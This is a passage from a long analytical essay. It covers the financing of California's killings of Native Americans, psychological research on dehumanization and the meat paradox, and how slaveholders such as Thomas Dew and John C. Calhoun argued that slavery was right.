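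Governor Peter Burnett told legislators in January 1851 that "a war of extermination will continue to be waged between the races". Madley treats this as evidence of intent to destroy the Indians. The longer passage in *The California Militia and “Expeditions Against the Indians”, 1850* (Johnston-Dodds, 2002) reads more like a prediction, since Burnett went on to express "painful regret" and called the outcome inevitable. But according to the journalist Erin Blakemore, he also set aside state money to arm local militias against the Indians.

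California borrowed to pay for the campaigns, so a militiaman could profit from clearing land even if he did not want it himself. An act of May 1852 provided up to $600,000 for "expeditions against the Indians" through ten-year bonds at 7 per cent interest, as Judge Van Dyke recounted in *Reis v. State*, a bondholder's claim for interest that reached court decades later. The legislators expected Congress to repay the money, and in 1861 Congress did cover expenses for operations against Indians. Two volumes of accounts for expeditions between 1851 and 1859 survive in the California State Archives' *Military Department. Adjutant General. Indian War Papers*.

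#### Violence and disease

Madley's range for killings equals 8 to 13 per cent of the fall in population. Most of the rest of the decline came from disease, hunger, exposure and a shortage of births. The wiki article *California genocide* lists lower estimates of violent deaths: no more than 2,000 by Anderson, 4,300 by Cook and 4,500 by the state government. Madley told Newsweek that he had used conservative estimates.

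On any of these figures, direct killing accounts for a minority of the loss. Some of the diseases would have spread among Indians whatever the settlers' intentions, but many people died of illness after others had driven them from their food. At the Round Valley Reservation in 1860, officials expected Indian workers to live on 480 to 910 calories a day, and the ration later fell to 160 to 390. The reservations had hundreds of cattle, but the Indians were not allowed to eat the meat. Starving people die more easily of infections and have fewer live births. A fair count would need a category between murder and disease for deaths that people in authority caused or could easily have prevented. Nobody can say exactly how many of these deaths there were.

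The rate of loss also rose after the Americans took over. A reviewer in *The Southwestern Historical Quarterly* (1945) reported that six tribes in conflict with the Spanish system shrank by 0.8 per cent a year between 1800 and 1848. Madley's totals imply a fall of nearly 6 per cent a year under the Americans. Like Wolfe later, the reviewer contrasted the Spaniards, who built Indians into their economy as workers, with the Anglo-Americans, who shut them out. The comparison makes Spanish rule look somewhat less deadly than it was, because the six tribes lived outside the missions, and Indians inside the missions were under much closer control.

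#### Forced labour during the killing

Exploitation continued after displacement began. California's first legislature passed an Act for the Government and Protection of Indians, and California Indian History's *Involuntary Servitude, Apprenticeship, and Slavery of Native Americans in California* describes how later amendments legalized the enslavement of Indians. An 1860 amendment made legal slave raids possible. Settlers took an estimated 10,000 to 27,000 Indians for forced labour, including several thousand children.

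Some Californians saw the two patterns as competing policies. In four months of 1860, settlers in Mendocino County killed more Indians than had died in a century of Spanish and Mexican rule. A legislative committee investigated, and most of its members blamed the whites. The California State Military Museum's *California and the Indian Wars* records that one member, J. B. Lamar, dissented. He proposed assigning the Indians to local ranchers as servants, with laws to stop anyone from interfering between master and servant. Unlike extermination, this would have kept the Indians alive. But Lamar also called them cowardly, and nothing in his plan suggests he liked them any more than the killers did.

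### Where gain stops explaining the cruelty

In all these cases, people who refrained from doing harm would have lost the profit to others. A planter who freed his slaves lost income to planters who didn't, and a farmer who gave his hens more room had to charge more for eggs. A settler who left an Indian valley alone could expect the next party to take it. The victims could do little to deter the harm. The stronger side could also usually rely on the state, which returned runaway slaves, enforced ownership of animals or paid for the militia.

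The three motives differ mainly in what the person responsible loses when a victim dies. An owner who worked a slave to death lost something he had paid for, although he might accept the loss if a replacement was cheap. A chicken farmer loses money if a bird dies too early but plans to have it slaughtered at six weeks. A settler who wanted a valley lost nothing when its inhabitants died. This is probably why displacement could turn into extermination so quickly, while slavery could continue for centuries.

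But some of the cruelty went well beyond any gain. Vigilantes who set out to avenge the two ranchers began by murdering Indians who worked on farms and ranches in the Napa and Sonoma valleys, which deprived other whites of workers. Newsweek retells the story of four ranchers who tracked a band of Yana Indians to a cave and killed about 30 of them. One of the four found that his heavy rifle tore the children up too badly, so he shot them with a revolver instead. He evidently felt something at the sight, but it changed only his weapon. Revenge, fear and hatred seem to explain these killings better than a wish for land does, though competition for land had brought the two sides into conflict.

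Status is another motive, which financial accounts can miss. Domar noticed that in early nineteenth-century Russian novels a landowner's standing depended on how many "souls", or male serfs, he owned, and that writers seldom mentioned the size of his estate. Domar thought this way of judging landowners had probably outlived the labour shortage that caused it, and he allowed that owners might keep slaves for prestige even after slavery had stopped being profitable.

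## How exploited people come to be seen as less than human

People exploited others or drove them out for profit and land, but those motives don't explain how so many people tolerated the cruelty involved. A common explanation is dehumanization, which means seeing or describing people as lacking human qualities. Most people feel some sympathy and obligation towards other humans, so on this account they find it easier to hurt someone who doesn't seem quite human.

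The account could be wrong in at least two ways. People might adopt the belief only to excuse harm they were already doing for other reasons, or they might never believe it and call their victims animals simply because they hate them.

### Like animals or like machines

The psychologist Nick Haslam complained in *Dehumanization* (2006) that researchers had written about dehumanization for decades, usually without explaining what they meant by humanness. He thought "humanness" covered two sets of qualities. One set separates humans from other animals and includes self-control, refinement, moral sense and reasoning. People who appear to lack these qualities seem like animals, or sometimes like children. The other set seems central to human nature whether or not animals share it, and includes warmth, emotion, curiosity and a will of one's own. People who appear to lack these seem like machines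 or objects.

In three studies, Haslam and his colleagues asked people to rate how far personality traits were unique to humans and how far they were part of human nature. People were no more likely to see a trait as part of human nature if they thought it was unique to humans, and were sometimes less likely to.

Haslam associates likening people to animals with disgust and contempt, and finds it mostly in ethnic conflict. He associates likening people to machines with indifference, and takes his main examples from medicine and technology, such as doctors who attend to test results and ignore what the patient feels. Likening people to machines resembles one of the failures of sympathy Byrnes lists, in which the observer has a gut sense that the victim is an automaton.

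The same person can see others as both objects and animals, and slaveholders probably did. Haslam cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ways to treat someone as an object, which includes treating them as a tool, as property, and as interchangeable with others of their type. That fairly describes how planters bought field hands. Racist writers also described "savages" as brutish and able to stand unusual amounts of pain, a belief that would have made it easier for an overseer to justify hurting them.

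### How psychologists measure it

Infrahumanization is a mild form of dehumanization in which people attribute to an outgroup fewer of the complex emotions that they think only humans have. To measure it, researchers ask people which emotions a group typically feels, using a list that mixes emotions people think animals share, such as fear and pleasure, with complex ones, such as nostalgia and guilt. *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization* (Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues, 2023) describes the first studies, which compared students from the Canary Islands and mainland Spain. The students attributed more of the complex emotions to their own group but attributed the simple ones equally to both groups.

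Such a result is hard to interpret. People also think of complex emotions as more moral and slower to develop, so students who attribute fewer of them to another group may only think its members immature or unpleasant. When researchers used unflattering complex emotions, such as resentment, participants attributed more of them to outgroups than to their own group, which would be unlikely if they were denying those groups' humanity.

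In 2015, Nour Kteily and colleagues introduced a much blunter measure, the "Ascent of Man" scale. Participants see the popular picture of human evolution, in which five silhouettes lead from an ancestor on all fours to an upright human, and rate how evolved a group is. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have since given the scale to thousands of people in dozens of countries. Participants often rate other groups as less than fully human, but a participant who merely loathes a group might give it a low rating to express that loathing.

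Brain scans may avoid this problem, because people can't easily use them to make a point. Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske (2006) scanned people's brains while showing them pictures of different social groups. Pictures of groups that disgusted the participants, such as homeless people, did not activate the medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other people. But the sample was small, and low activity in one brain region is only indirect evidence that participants saw these groups as less than human, since a participant could fail to wonder what a homeless man was thinking without doubting that he was human.

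Other researchers look for denial of mind, which means attributing less thought or feeling to a being than one otherwise would. They ask directly whether someone can plan, feel pain or love.

Studies disagree about whether children dehumanize peers who don't conform to gender norms. *Experimental Evidence of Peer Gender Nonconformity Triggering Dehumanization in Children* reports that they do, while *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children’s Evaluation of Gender Nonconforming Peers* found neither of the subtle forms of dehumanization it tested for.

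### Why humiliate someone who isn't human?

The psychologists Harriet Over and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Kate Manne doubt that dehumanization explains as much violence as people suppose. Perpetrators often try to degrade their victims. They hold show trials, make victims watch each other suffer, and tell them why they deserve it, which nobody would bother to do to a rat. Perpetrators also call their victims criminals and traitors, which only humans can be. On this view, calling someone a cockroach is an insult because the target is human and wants others to treat them as human.

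Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) retell one of Manne's examples in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*. Elliot Rodger, who committed a mass shooting in Isla Vista, California, in 2014, claimed to be punishing women for ignoring him. He knew that women could think, love and choose, and he was enraged that they hadn't chosen him. People seldom take revenge on vermin, so the vigilantes who set out to avenge two ranchers in California in 1849 also seem to have seen their targets as human.

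The objection is weaker against infrahumanization. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues point out that someone can believe a group is incapable of the finer emotions and still know that its members are human. Such a person would easily understand that the group's members can feel humiliated.

Some experimental evidence also supports the critics. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (2023) argues that comparing people to animals leads to harm by making them seem unpleasant. If so, calling someone a "liar" or "thief" might lead to harm in much the same way as calling them a "rat".

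### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

Rai and colleagues suggest that dehumanization encourages instrumental violence but not moral violence. In instrumental violence, people knowingly harm someone to get something else, without particularly wanting the victim to suffer. In moral violence, they harm someone because they think the victim deserves it. The researchers expected denial of a victim's thoughts and feelings to encourage harm for gain, since it dulls sympathy, but not punishment, because a punisher wants the victim to be capable of guilt and of understanding the pain.

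They tested this in five online experiments with Americans. In the first, 187 people gave their views on either instrumental violence (sweatshop labor and animal experiments) or moral violence (executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers). People who saw less mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more willing to accept sweatshop goods and animal experiments (a correlation of −0.39 between mind and approval). For moral violence, the correlation was close to zero (−0.01). The second experiment, with 101 people, used drone strikes for both kinds of violence. People who saw less mind in Iraqi civilians approved more of strikes that killed civilians as a side effect, but seeing less mind in terrorists was not associated with more approval of strikes that killed them.

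Surveys can't show which belief came first, so the third experiment changed how participants saw the victim. In it, 363 people imagined breaking a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read only that he was a man, while others read that he was John, a 29-year-old who was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. On a seven-point scale, willingness to break his thumb for money averaged 4.64 for the anonymous man and 3.90 for John. Willingness to punish him was about the same either way, at 4.04 and 4.13.

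This result is less conclusive than it looks. The claim that the description matters more when the motive is money depends on a difference that fell short of the usual standard of significance when tested directly (*P* = 0.086). The injury to the man's thumb was also hypothetical. Participants read nothing degrading about the anonymous man, so he was not very dehumanized, and the experiment may show only that people are less willing to hurt someone after learning a little about him.

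Still, the distinction between gain and punishment helps us think about exploitation. A planter who wanted cotton picked gained nothing if his field hands understood why they suffered, and believing that they suffered little could make him more comfortable. But slavery mixed the two kinds of violence. An owner who whipped a runaway was protecting his income, and he may also have felt that the runaway had wronged him. An owner who thought of a man as a tool while the work went well could still blame him as a human being when it went badly.

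### The case that dehumanization is more than dislike

Most of the debate since 2017 concerns moral violence. Critics of Rai's experiments argued that broader kinds of dehumanization might encourage it. In *Reply to Fincher et al*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) noted that the critics agreed with them about harm done for gain.

Some evidence supports the critics. Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013), in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, found that people who dehumanized an offender wanted a harsher sentence, however outraged they were, and that dislike of the offender did not explain this. But *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (2024) reports that attributing nasty traits to offenders predicted punishment better than dehumanizing them did.

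Landry and colleagues made the largest attempt to separate dehumanization from dislike. They studied only explicit statements that a group is less than human, and began by combining 120 existing studies, which had about 128,000 participants in total. Support for violence correlated more strongly with dehumanization (0.35) than with dislike (0.16). When they put both into one statistical model, only dehumanization still predicted support for violence.

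Most of those studies had measured dislike only by how coldly people felt toward the other group, which doesn't capture hatred well. So the researchers surveyed 3,773 people in seven new samples and also asked about hatred, disgust and how evil they thought the other group was. Russians and Ukrainians rated each other during their war, and Israelis and Palestinians did so in the month after the attack of October 2023. In every sample, people who dehumanized the other group more were more likely to support extreme violence against it, even when their other negative feelings were equally strong.

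They also asked people who had placed a group at 70 or below on the hundred-point scale whether they meant it literally. Some 59 per cent said they truly believed the group was less than human, and the rest said they were expressing something else. Those who said they meant it literally made up about a fifth of everyone in the samples where the question was asked. This suggests that such talk is not always metaphor, though the critics were evidently right about a large minority.

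Landry and colleagues think that the two sides of the debate over dehumanization use the word for different things. Researchers who use it to mean denial of mind tend to conclude that it has little to do with atrocities, because killers often see their victims as clever and wicked. Researchers who use it to mean openly calling a group subhuman conclude that it matters a great deal. A person can call enemies subhuman without denying that they have minds, by thinking of them as intelligent but too depraved to count as human. People can also see a group as subhuman without hating it. Some European colonizers apparently felt warmly towards indigenous people while believing that these people lacked a rational soul.

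### Does the belief come before the harm?

If dehumanization causes harm, reducing it should make people less willing to harm the group they dehumanize. Landry and colleagues tested this with 753 Americans. About half read an article and watched a video in which Russian soldiers expressed remorse for invading Ukraine, while the rest saw neither. Those who saw the material dehumanized Russian soldiers less, and their support for Ukrainian war crimes against the soldiers fell by 0.59 points on a seven-point scale. But they also disliked the soldiers less. The researchers estimated statistically that reduced dehumanization accounted for most of the change, though they acknowledge that this method cannot prove the order of events.

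In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) studied what Nazi propagandists wrote about Jews between 1927 and 1945. In about 57,000 words from 140 translated items, they counted terms for experience, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", and terms for agency, such as "plan" and "think". If denying that Jews had feelings helped make the genocide possible, terms for experience should have become rarer before July 1941, which the researchers treat as the start of the Holocaust.

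They did find a decline. It was small, but such terms became more common in passages from the same propaganda that weren't about Jews, and words for negative emotion showed no trend that could explain it. After July 1941, terms for agency became more common in passages about Jews, as propagandists wrote more about plans, goals and evil. The researchers suggest that the propagandists were portraying Jews as cunning demons, perhaps to comfort the men doing the shooting or because Germany had begun to lose the war.

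The early decline is the more interesting result, though it rests on patchy records. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, and most of the gaps fell before the killing began. The later jump in agency terms is weaker evidence about Jews in particular, since passages about other subjects showed a jump of nearly the same size. Word counts also ignore context. The dictionary counts "sadistic" as a term for experience, but a writer who calls Jews sadistic is unlikely to be encouraging sympathy for their feelings.

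#### Excuses after the fact

Emanuele Castano and Roger Giner-Sorolla tested the opposite order, in which people harm a group first and think less of it afterwards. In one experiment, participants read a story in which humans either had or had not caused the deaths of many extraterrestrials, then rated how strongly the aliens felt each of 59 emotions. Participants who read that humans were responsible attributed fewer complex emotions to the aliens. Castano and Giner-Sorolla found broadly the same result with British people rating Indigenous Australians and white Americans rating Native Americans. Other researchers found something similar among Serbs reminded of the genocide of Bosnian Muslims.

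Several of these experiments used small groups of students, and the main statistical test didn't always reach significance. In *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?*, Brennan, Enock and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in three larger studies, and registered their plans before collecting data. In the first, 252 people in Britain read about Lagos, in Nigeria. Some read that climate change was hurting its residents and that people in Britain shared the blame, some read that oil companies were to blame, and the rest read nothing about harm. The researchers also asked British people about workers in the supply chains of cheap fashion.

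Participants felt more responsible when the text blamed people like them, but they did not attribute fewer complex emotions to the victims. They mostly thought that people who had been harmed would feel bad.

Brennan's result doesn't rule out excuses after the fact, because sharing the blame for a warming climate is very different from belonging to a nation that committed a massacre. A personal motive may also matter more than collective guilt. In another experiment, Rai and colleagues asked some people to imagine pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for $10. These participants rated the stranger's capacity for thought and feeling at 3.91 out of 5, compared with 4.46 among people who imagined no harm. Participants who imagined pricking an evil stranger as punishment did not give lower ratings, and they gave higher ones if the evil stranger was asleep.

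So an imaginary $10 was enough to make people think somewhat less of a stranger's mind before they had done anything to him. A slaveholder stood to lose his living and had years to get used to the idea, but none of these experiments put anyone in a position like his.

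## How people who care about animals come to eat them

Most people like eating animals, and many of them also hate the thought of an animal in pain. Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian named this conflict the meat paradox in 2010. Psychologists can't give volunteers a slaveholder's stake in cruelty, but they can study meat eaters, who have a smaller stake of the same kind and many of whom say they dislike the harm they benefit from.

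### What Americans tell pollsters

In October 2017 the Sentience Institute polled 1,094 American adults about farming. Anthis (2017), in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017*, gives the share who agreed with each statement, leaving out people with no opinion:

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Whether to eat animals is a personal choice | 97.5% |
| Farmed animals feel pain about as much as humans do | 87.3% |
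| The animal products I buy usually come from humanely treated animals | 75.4% |
| The way the food industry uses animals makes me somewhat uncomfortable | 69.6% |
| I support a ban on factory farming | 48.9% |
| I support a ban on slaughterhouses | 47.4% |
| I support a ban on animal farming | 32.5% |

Norwood and Murray, two agricultural economists at Oklahoma State University, thought the slaughterhouse figure "frankly seemed outrageous", since more than 90 per cent of Americans regularly eat meat. They repeated the questions in their monthly poll, expecting to find a fault, but 47 per cent of respondents supported a ban on slaughterhouses (Norwood and Murray, 2018, *Food Demand Survey*). They then asked the supporters whether they had known that slaughterhouses are where livestock are killed, and that they couldn't eat meat without them. About 27 per cent of the supporters had not. Counting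 them as opponents still left 34 per cent of respondents in favour.

Norwood and Murray thought even 34 per cent was too high, because earlier questions about discomfort with the food industry might have made people less favourable to meat. But only 5.5 per cent of their respondents were vegetarian or vegan, so on these figures roughly a quarter must have both eaten meat and supported the ban.

Support for banning slaughterhouses falls sharply when people hear arguments against it. In Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, Neil Dullaghan describes two surveys from 2022 that explained what slaughterhouses are and gave arguments for and against a ban. In the larger one, with 2,698 Americans, 16 per cent supported a ban and 68 per cent opposed it. Dullaghan doubts the economists' check on understanding, because people may say they understood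 a question to avoid embarrassment. A weakness of his own wording is that the case against the ban included a statement that existing practices are humane, which may have reassured people who would otherwise have supported it.

Some people who want to ban a product they buy may be consistent, because one shopper who gives up eggs makes almost no difference to hens, while a ban would change what everyone buys. Rethink Priorities cites research on cage-free eggs in which many people voted to ban a product they purchased. In a 2023 survey reported by Sentient Media, 75 per cent of American adults favoured a ban on new factory farms, though such a ban would leave existing ones in business.

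The answers about humane treatment are harder to explain this way. Nearly all American farmed animals live on factory farms, so unless people consider those farms humane, most of the 75 per cent must be wrong about what they buy. Some of this is probably ignorance, since few shoppers have been inside a chicken shed. But Americans seem to find it easier to believe that farm animals are well treated than that they can't suffer. On Byrnes's list of ways sympathy fails, this is the case where the victim seems to be doing well.

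### From the reminder to the meal

Bastian and his colleagues explain the meat paradox as a case of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their own beliefs. Being reminded that meat came from an animal causes this discomfort, and meat eaters can relieve it by giving up meat or by changing how they think about the animal. Most change how they think about the animal and keep eating meat.

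People who care about animals usually buy pork and beef without thinking of pigs and cows, and the meat often looks nothing like an animal. In *Why People Love Animals Yet Continue to Eat Them*, Piazza describes an experiment in which Jonas Kunst and Sigrid Hohle showed people chicken as a whole headless bird, in pieces or as mince. The whole bird made meat eaters think more about the animal, which increased their empathy and reduced their appetite. People can buy mince because it is cheap and easy to cook, without meaning to avoid the thought of the animal.

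Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, gave people either dried beef or dried nuts and then asked them about animals. The beef eaters felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave a cow a lower moral status. Eating beef only indirectly affected how capable of suffering they thought the cow was.

In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues first asked 63 meat-eating Australian students to rate 32 kinds of animal on ten mental capacities, such as pain, memory and planning. The more mind the students saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42). But this could simply mean that people prefer to eat animals they already consider less mentally capable.

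In the second study, 66 meat-eating students saw a picture of a cow or a lamb and read that it would move to another paddock and eat grass. After an unrelated task, they saw the other animal and read that it would go to a slaughterhouse to become meat. They rated each animal on 15 mental capacities, using a seven-point scale. The grazing animal averaged 4.30 and the one bound for slaughter 4.08. A separate group of 57 vegetarians rated the two animals almost identically, at 5.06 and 5.07.

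The third study tested whether people deny minds more when they are about to eat. Eight students dropped out because they didn't want to taste meat. The remaining 120 agreed that they might have to, and rated the mind of a cow or a sheep. About twenty minutes later, the experimenters had them write an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket, and set out a plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples. Some students expected to taste the meat and others an apple. The experimenters then left to fetch plates, and asked the students to rate another animal in the meantime.

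| | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to eat meat | 4.31 | 4.03 |
| Expected to eat an apple | 4.40 | 4.38 |

Everyone had just written about meat production, so thinking about it can't by itself explain why only the first group's ratings fell. This result also helps with a flaw in the second study, where the animal bound for slaughter always came second. Students might have rated it lower because they were getting bored, but boredom should also have lowered the apple group's and the vegetarians' ratings.

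The evidence for discomfort is weaker. Students who expected meat didn't report feeling significantly worse than those who expected an apple. In discussing the result, Bastian and colleagues argued that they wouldn't expect a difference, because students could reduce their discomfort by lowering their ratings before anyone asked about their mood. Students who lowered their ratings more did feel slightly better (a correlation of −0.19 with negative feelings). But the researchers never measured the discomfort before it could fade. They also ended the session before the tasting, so they couldn't tell whether denying an animal's mind led anyone to eat more of it.

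### Replications

Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the first two studies with 959 American meat eaters and registered their plans in advance. The correlation between how much mind people attributed to an animal and their willingness to eat it was −0.45, close to the original result. The average mind rating was 4.81 for the grazing animal and 4.66 for the one going to slaughter, a somewhat smaller effect than before (0.30 standard deviations instead of 0.40).

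This makes it unlikely that the original results were flukes, but the cause of the drop is less certain. Jacobs and colleagues again showed the animal bound for slaughter second and had no vegetarians for comparison. They also didn't repeat the third study, which is the best evidence that appetite is the motive. Urban, Beran and colleagues (2022), in *Don't mind meat (replication of Study 2 from Bastian et al., 2012)*, registered a plan to test whether the effect is stronger in people who eat meat.

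In 2019, Catarina Possidónio and colleagues did not find the link between edibility and perceived mind when they used a different set of animals that included many mammals and birds. Jacobs and colleagues concede that the result depends on which animals researchers choose. In their own data, the correlation almost disappears when they compare people instead of animals, because people who credited animals in general with more mind were barely less willing to eat them (−0.06).

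### Knowing the facts and ignoring them

People can also accept that an animal has a mind and then disregard that. Piazza and Loughnan (2016), in *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, tested this with pigs, tapirs and an invented species called trablans. Each meat eater read about one of the three, and read either that it could outperform dogs at certain problems or that dogs outperformed it. They then read that people were confining, mistreating and slaughtering the animal for meat, in places where people really eat it or, for trablans, on a fictional planet.

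Piazza recounts that people who read that tapirs or trablans were clever judged the treatment of those species more harshly. People who read that pigs were clever believed it, and rated pigs as intelligent as the other two species, but didn't judge their treatment any more harshly. They evidently thought intelligence mattered, except in an animal they might eat themselves.

Faunalytics' *Meat Consumption, Moral Reasoning, And Age* describes another experiment, in which adults who read that cows were highly intelligent expected a character called John to feel bad about eating hamburgers and to think it wrong. The same information did not change the judgments of adults who were asked whether they themselves thought it was wrong. Children gave much the same answer for John as for themselves.

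Avoiding a fact may be easier than disregarding it. Leach, Piazza and colleagues studied this in Britain and the United States, partly by showing people internet pop-ups about animals' minds. People more committed to eating meat were more inclined to close pop-ups about the minds of food animals. They treated information about pets' minds much as other people did, and in some of the studies the same was true of information about unintelligent food animals. A general lack of interest in animals would not produce this pattern, and they seem instead to have avoided the information most likely to make them uncomfortable about eating meat.

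### Natural, normal, necessary and nice

The psychologist and activist Melanie Joy argued that people have defended slavery, gender inequality and the use of animals by calling them natural, normal and necessary. Piazza and his colleagues asked American meat eaters why it is okay to eat meat and found all three justifications, along with a fourth, that meat is nice. Many people also claimed that farmers treat and slaughter the animals humanely, or that they themselves tried to buy humane meat. In an Australian sample, about 7 per cent said they ate only humane or free-range animal products.

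These reasons differ in how much they depend on the facts. "Necessary" is a claim about health that may be true for someone with little else to eat, but is much less plausible for someone who lives near a supermarket. "Nice" is true for most people who say it, but it only explains what they gain from eating meat. "Natural" and "normal" would justify almost anything humans have done for long enough.

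Still, people may sincerely believe that custom makes a practice acceptable. Piazza and his colleagues told 173 British people about a South American culture that ate tapir or wild boar. The participants found eating these animals more acceptable if it was an old tradition than if someone had newly proposed it. They didn't eat the animals themselves, so they had no guilt about eating them to relieve.

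### Do people simply value animals less?

The meat paradox would be much less puzzling if people cared about animals only a little. Someone might think a pig can suffer, dislike the thought, and still consider bacon worth it. This would be speciesism, giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. Lucius Caviola and his colleagues have found that most people put humans ahead of animals even when their mental capacities are equal. If so, people can rank a pig far below a person without denying that it has a mind.

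Much of the evidence fits this explanation. In Bastian's second study, a reminder of slaughter lowered meat eaters' ratings by 0.22 points, but vegetarians rated the grazing animal 0.76 points higher than meat eaters did. The vegetarians were older and filled in the questionnaire near a vegetarian restaurant, so the comparison is rough. *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern (2024)* reports that vegetarians and vegans credit animals in general, even species that people often dislike, with more mind and moral standing. If meat eaters denied minds only to excuse their diet, the gap should appear mostly for animals they eat.

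But low concern for animals can't explain why the same students thought less of a cow or sheep when they expected to eat meat, or why a clever pig mattered less to people than a clever tapir. Ioannidou's *Minding some animals but not others* compared 558 people with different diets and found similar exceptions. Compared with other groups, pescatarians, who eat fish but no other meat, attributed less mind to aquatic animals relative to farmed land animals. Pescatarians and vegetarians both showed less moral concern for dairy cows than for beef cows, and less for laying hens than for chickens raised for meat, even though the animals in each pair belong to the same species. The survey can't show whether the diets or the attitudes came first, though, and someone who already thought fish were mindless would find it easier to become a pescatarian.

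People may also think less of any animal once they class it as food. In an experiment by Boyka Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian, participants read about tree kangaroos in Papua New Guinea. They attributed less suffering to the kangaroos if they also read that local people ate them, even if those people only collected kangaroos killed by a storm. The participants themselves did not eat the kangaroos and were not responsible for their deaths.

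All of these explanations are probably partly right. Most meat eaters seem to give animals little weight, and they learn from their culture which ones are food. Motivated reasoning then eases the discomfort that remains, and the changes that experimenters can produce in half an hour are small. Bastian and colleagues suggest that people who have repeatedly excused their meat eating over a lifetime may come to see farm animals as mindless and stop feeling the conflict. If they are right, some of what looks like indifference in adults began as an excuse, and a half-hour experiment would not detect this.

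### Children

Children have had less time than adults to make excuses for eating animals or to absorb other people's. Matti Wilks and colleagues found in 2021 that children were less inclined than adults to put humans first when they had to choose between saving people and saving animals.

Adults may put humans first for reasons other than social teaching. Some innate tendencies appear only as children grow up, and adults may also have reasons that children haven't thought of, such as how many others depend on the person they would save. Children also favor some animals over others. Piazza reviews studies in which children credited dogs with more intelligence and feeling than cows. Kindergarten children choosing between pairs of animals mostly preferred mammals to birds and birds to insects, and they liked cows, pigs and sheep much less than elephants or dolphins. But by kindergarten, children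 have already spent several years looking at picture books and eating meat, so these preferences aren't clearly innate.

Wanting to save an animal's life is also different from objecting to eating it. According to Piazza, using animals for food doesn't seem to bother most children, especially those who grow up in the countryside and know where meat comes from. To separate what children inherit from what they learn, researchers would have to compare children from societies that eat different animals, including some where hardly anyone eats meat.

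## How slaveholders argued that slavery was right

Slaveholders stood to lose far more than meat eaters do, and many of them argued in print for keeping slavery. Around the time of American independence, they usually excused it as a necessary evil, saying they could not end it without causing something worse. By the 1830s, a growing number called it good for everyone, including the slaves.

### From necessary evil to positive good

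Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves, wrote that slavery taught masters "unremitting despotism". According to Teaching American History's *Speech on Abolition Petitions*, the prevailing view among the founders was that slavery was an unavoidable evil. An owner who held this view could regret slavery without giving anything up.

In August 1831 Nat Turner led a slave rebellion in Virginia in which at least 55 white people died, and that winter the state's House of Delegates debated whether to end slavery. *Toward a Positive Good*, a history of the debate, follows a delegate named John Thompson Brown, who wanted to keep slavery the whole time but changed his reasons. In December he called slavery perhaps the greatest evil "that an angry Providence could inflict on a sinning people". By 18 January he was arguing that slavery in Virginia was neither criminal nor immoral, and that a slave was better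 off than four-fifths of humanity.

Virginia's legislators voted 67 to 60 to call slavery an evil (Gilliam, 2000), but they did not end it. Thomas Dew, a slaveholding professor at the College of William & Mary, then published a long defence of slavery, *Review of the Debate in the Virginia Legislature* (1832). The historian Stephen Oates, quoted in *T. R. Dew's A Review of the Debate in the Virginia Legislature* (Mark, 2025), says most white Virginians took Dew's arguments as final. In February 1837 John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, told the Senate that slavery was "a positive good".

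Meanwhile cotton was making slavery more valuable. CCCOnline's *The Cotton Revolution* reports that the five main cotton states grew more than 500 million pounds of cotton in 1835 and the country grew two billion in 1860. The enslaved population rose from almost 700,000 in 1790 to about two million in 1830 and nearly four million in 1860. By common estimates, owners could have sold the people they enslaved in 1860 for three billion dollars or more. Even in 1832, Dew valued Virginia's slaves at about $100 million, compared with $206 million for all the state's houses and land. Brown put the cost of buying and removing them at $115 million, more than 250 times the state's annual budget.

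But cotton doesn't fully explain the new doctrine. Dew and Brown were Virginians, and most of the cotton grew further south. A book review in the Virginia Quarterly Review notes that Dew thought Virginia "too far north for slave labor" and expected slavery to end there eventually. Brown also changed his argument within weeks, so a change in the cotton trade probably wasn't the reason. Cotton gave owners more to lose, but the need to answer critics fits the timing better, since Brown was responding to delegates who wanted emancipation and Calhoun was responding to abolitionist petitions.

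### The main arguments

Dew admitted that slavery was contrary to the general spirit of Christianity, but he denied that Christians therefore had to end it. He argued that the children of Israel had owned slaves, and that Jesus had lived among slaveholders without telling them to free anyone. Dew found nothing in the New Testament to disturb "the conscience of an honest slave holder". His argument appealed to reverence for scripture and offered devout owners relief from guilt.

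Dew's argument about the dangers of emancipation appealed to fear and to the duty to protect one's family. He predicted that freed people would not work, that the South would starve, and that poverty and resentment would lead to massacres. He also thought that white prejudice would keep freed people down regardless of the law, so freeing them would be cruel to them as well. He argued that even if slavery had begun as a sin, ending it would be a worse sin if doing so caused a catastrophe. Someone could accept that principle in good faith, but Dew's conclusion depends entirely on his prediction that emancipation would be catastrophic.

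Dew's evidence for the prediction was poor. He cited figures showing one conviction a year in Virginia for every 5,000 free Black people, every 16,000 white people and every 22,000 slaves, and inferred that freedom led to crime. But owners usually punished slaves themselves and lost a worker whenever a slave went to prison, so many offences by slaves would not have led to convictions.

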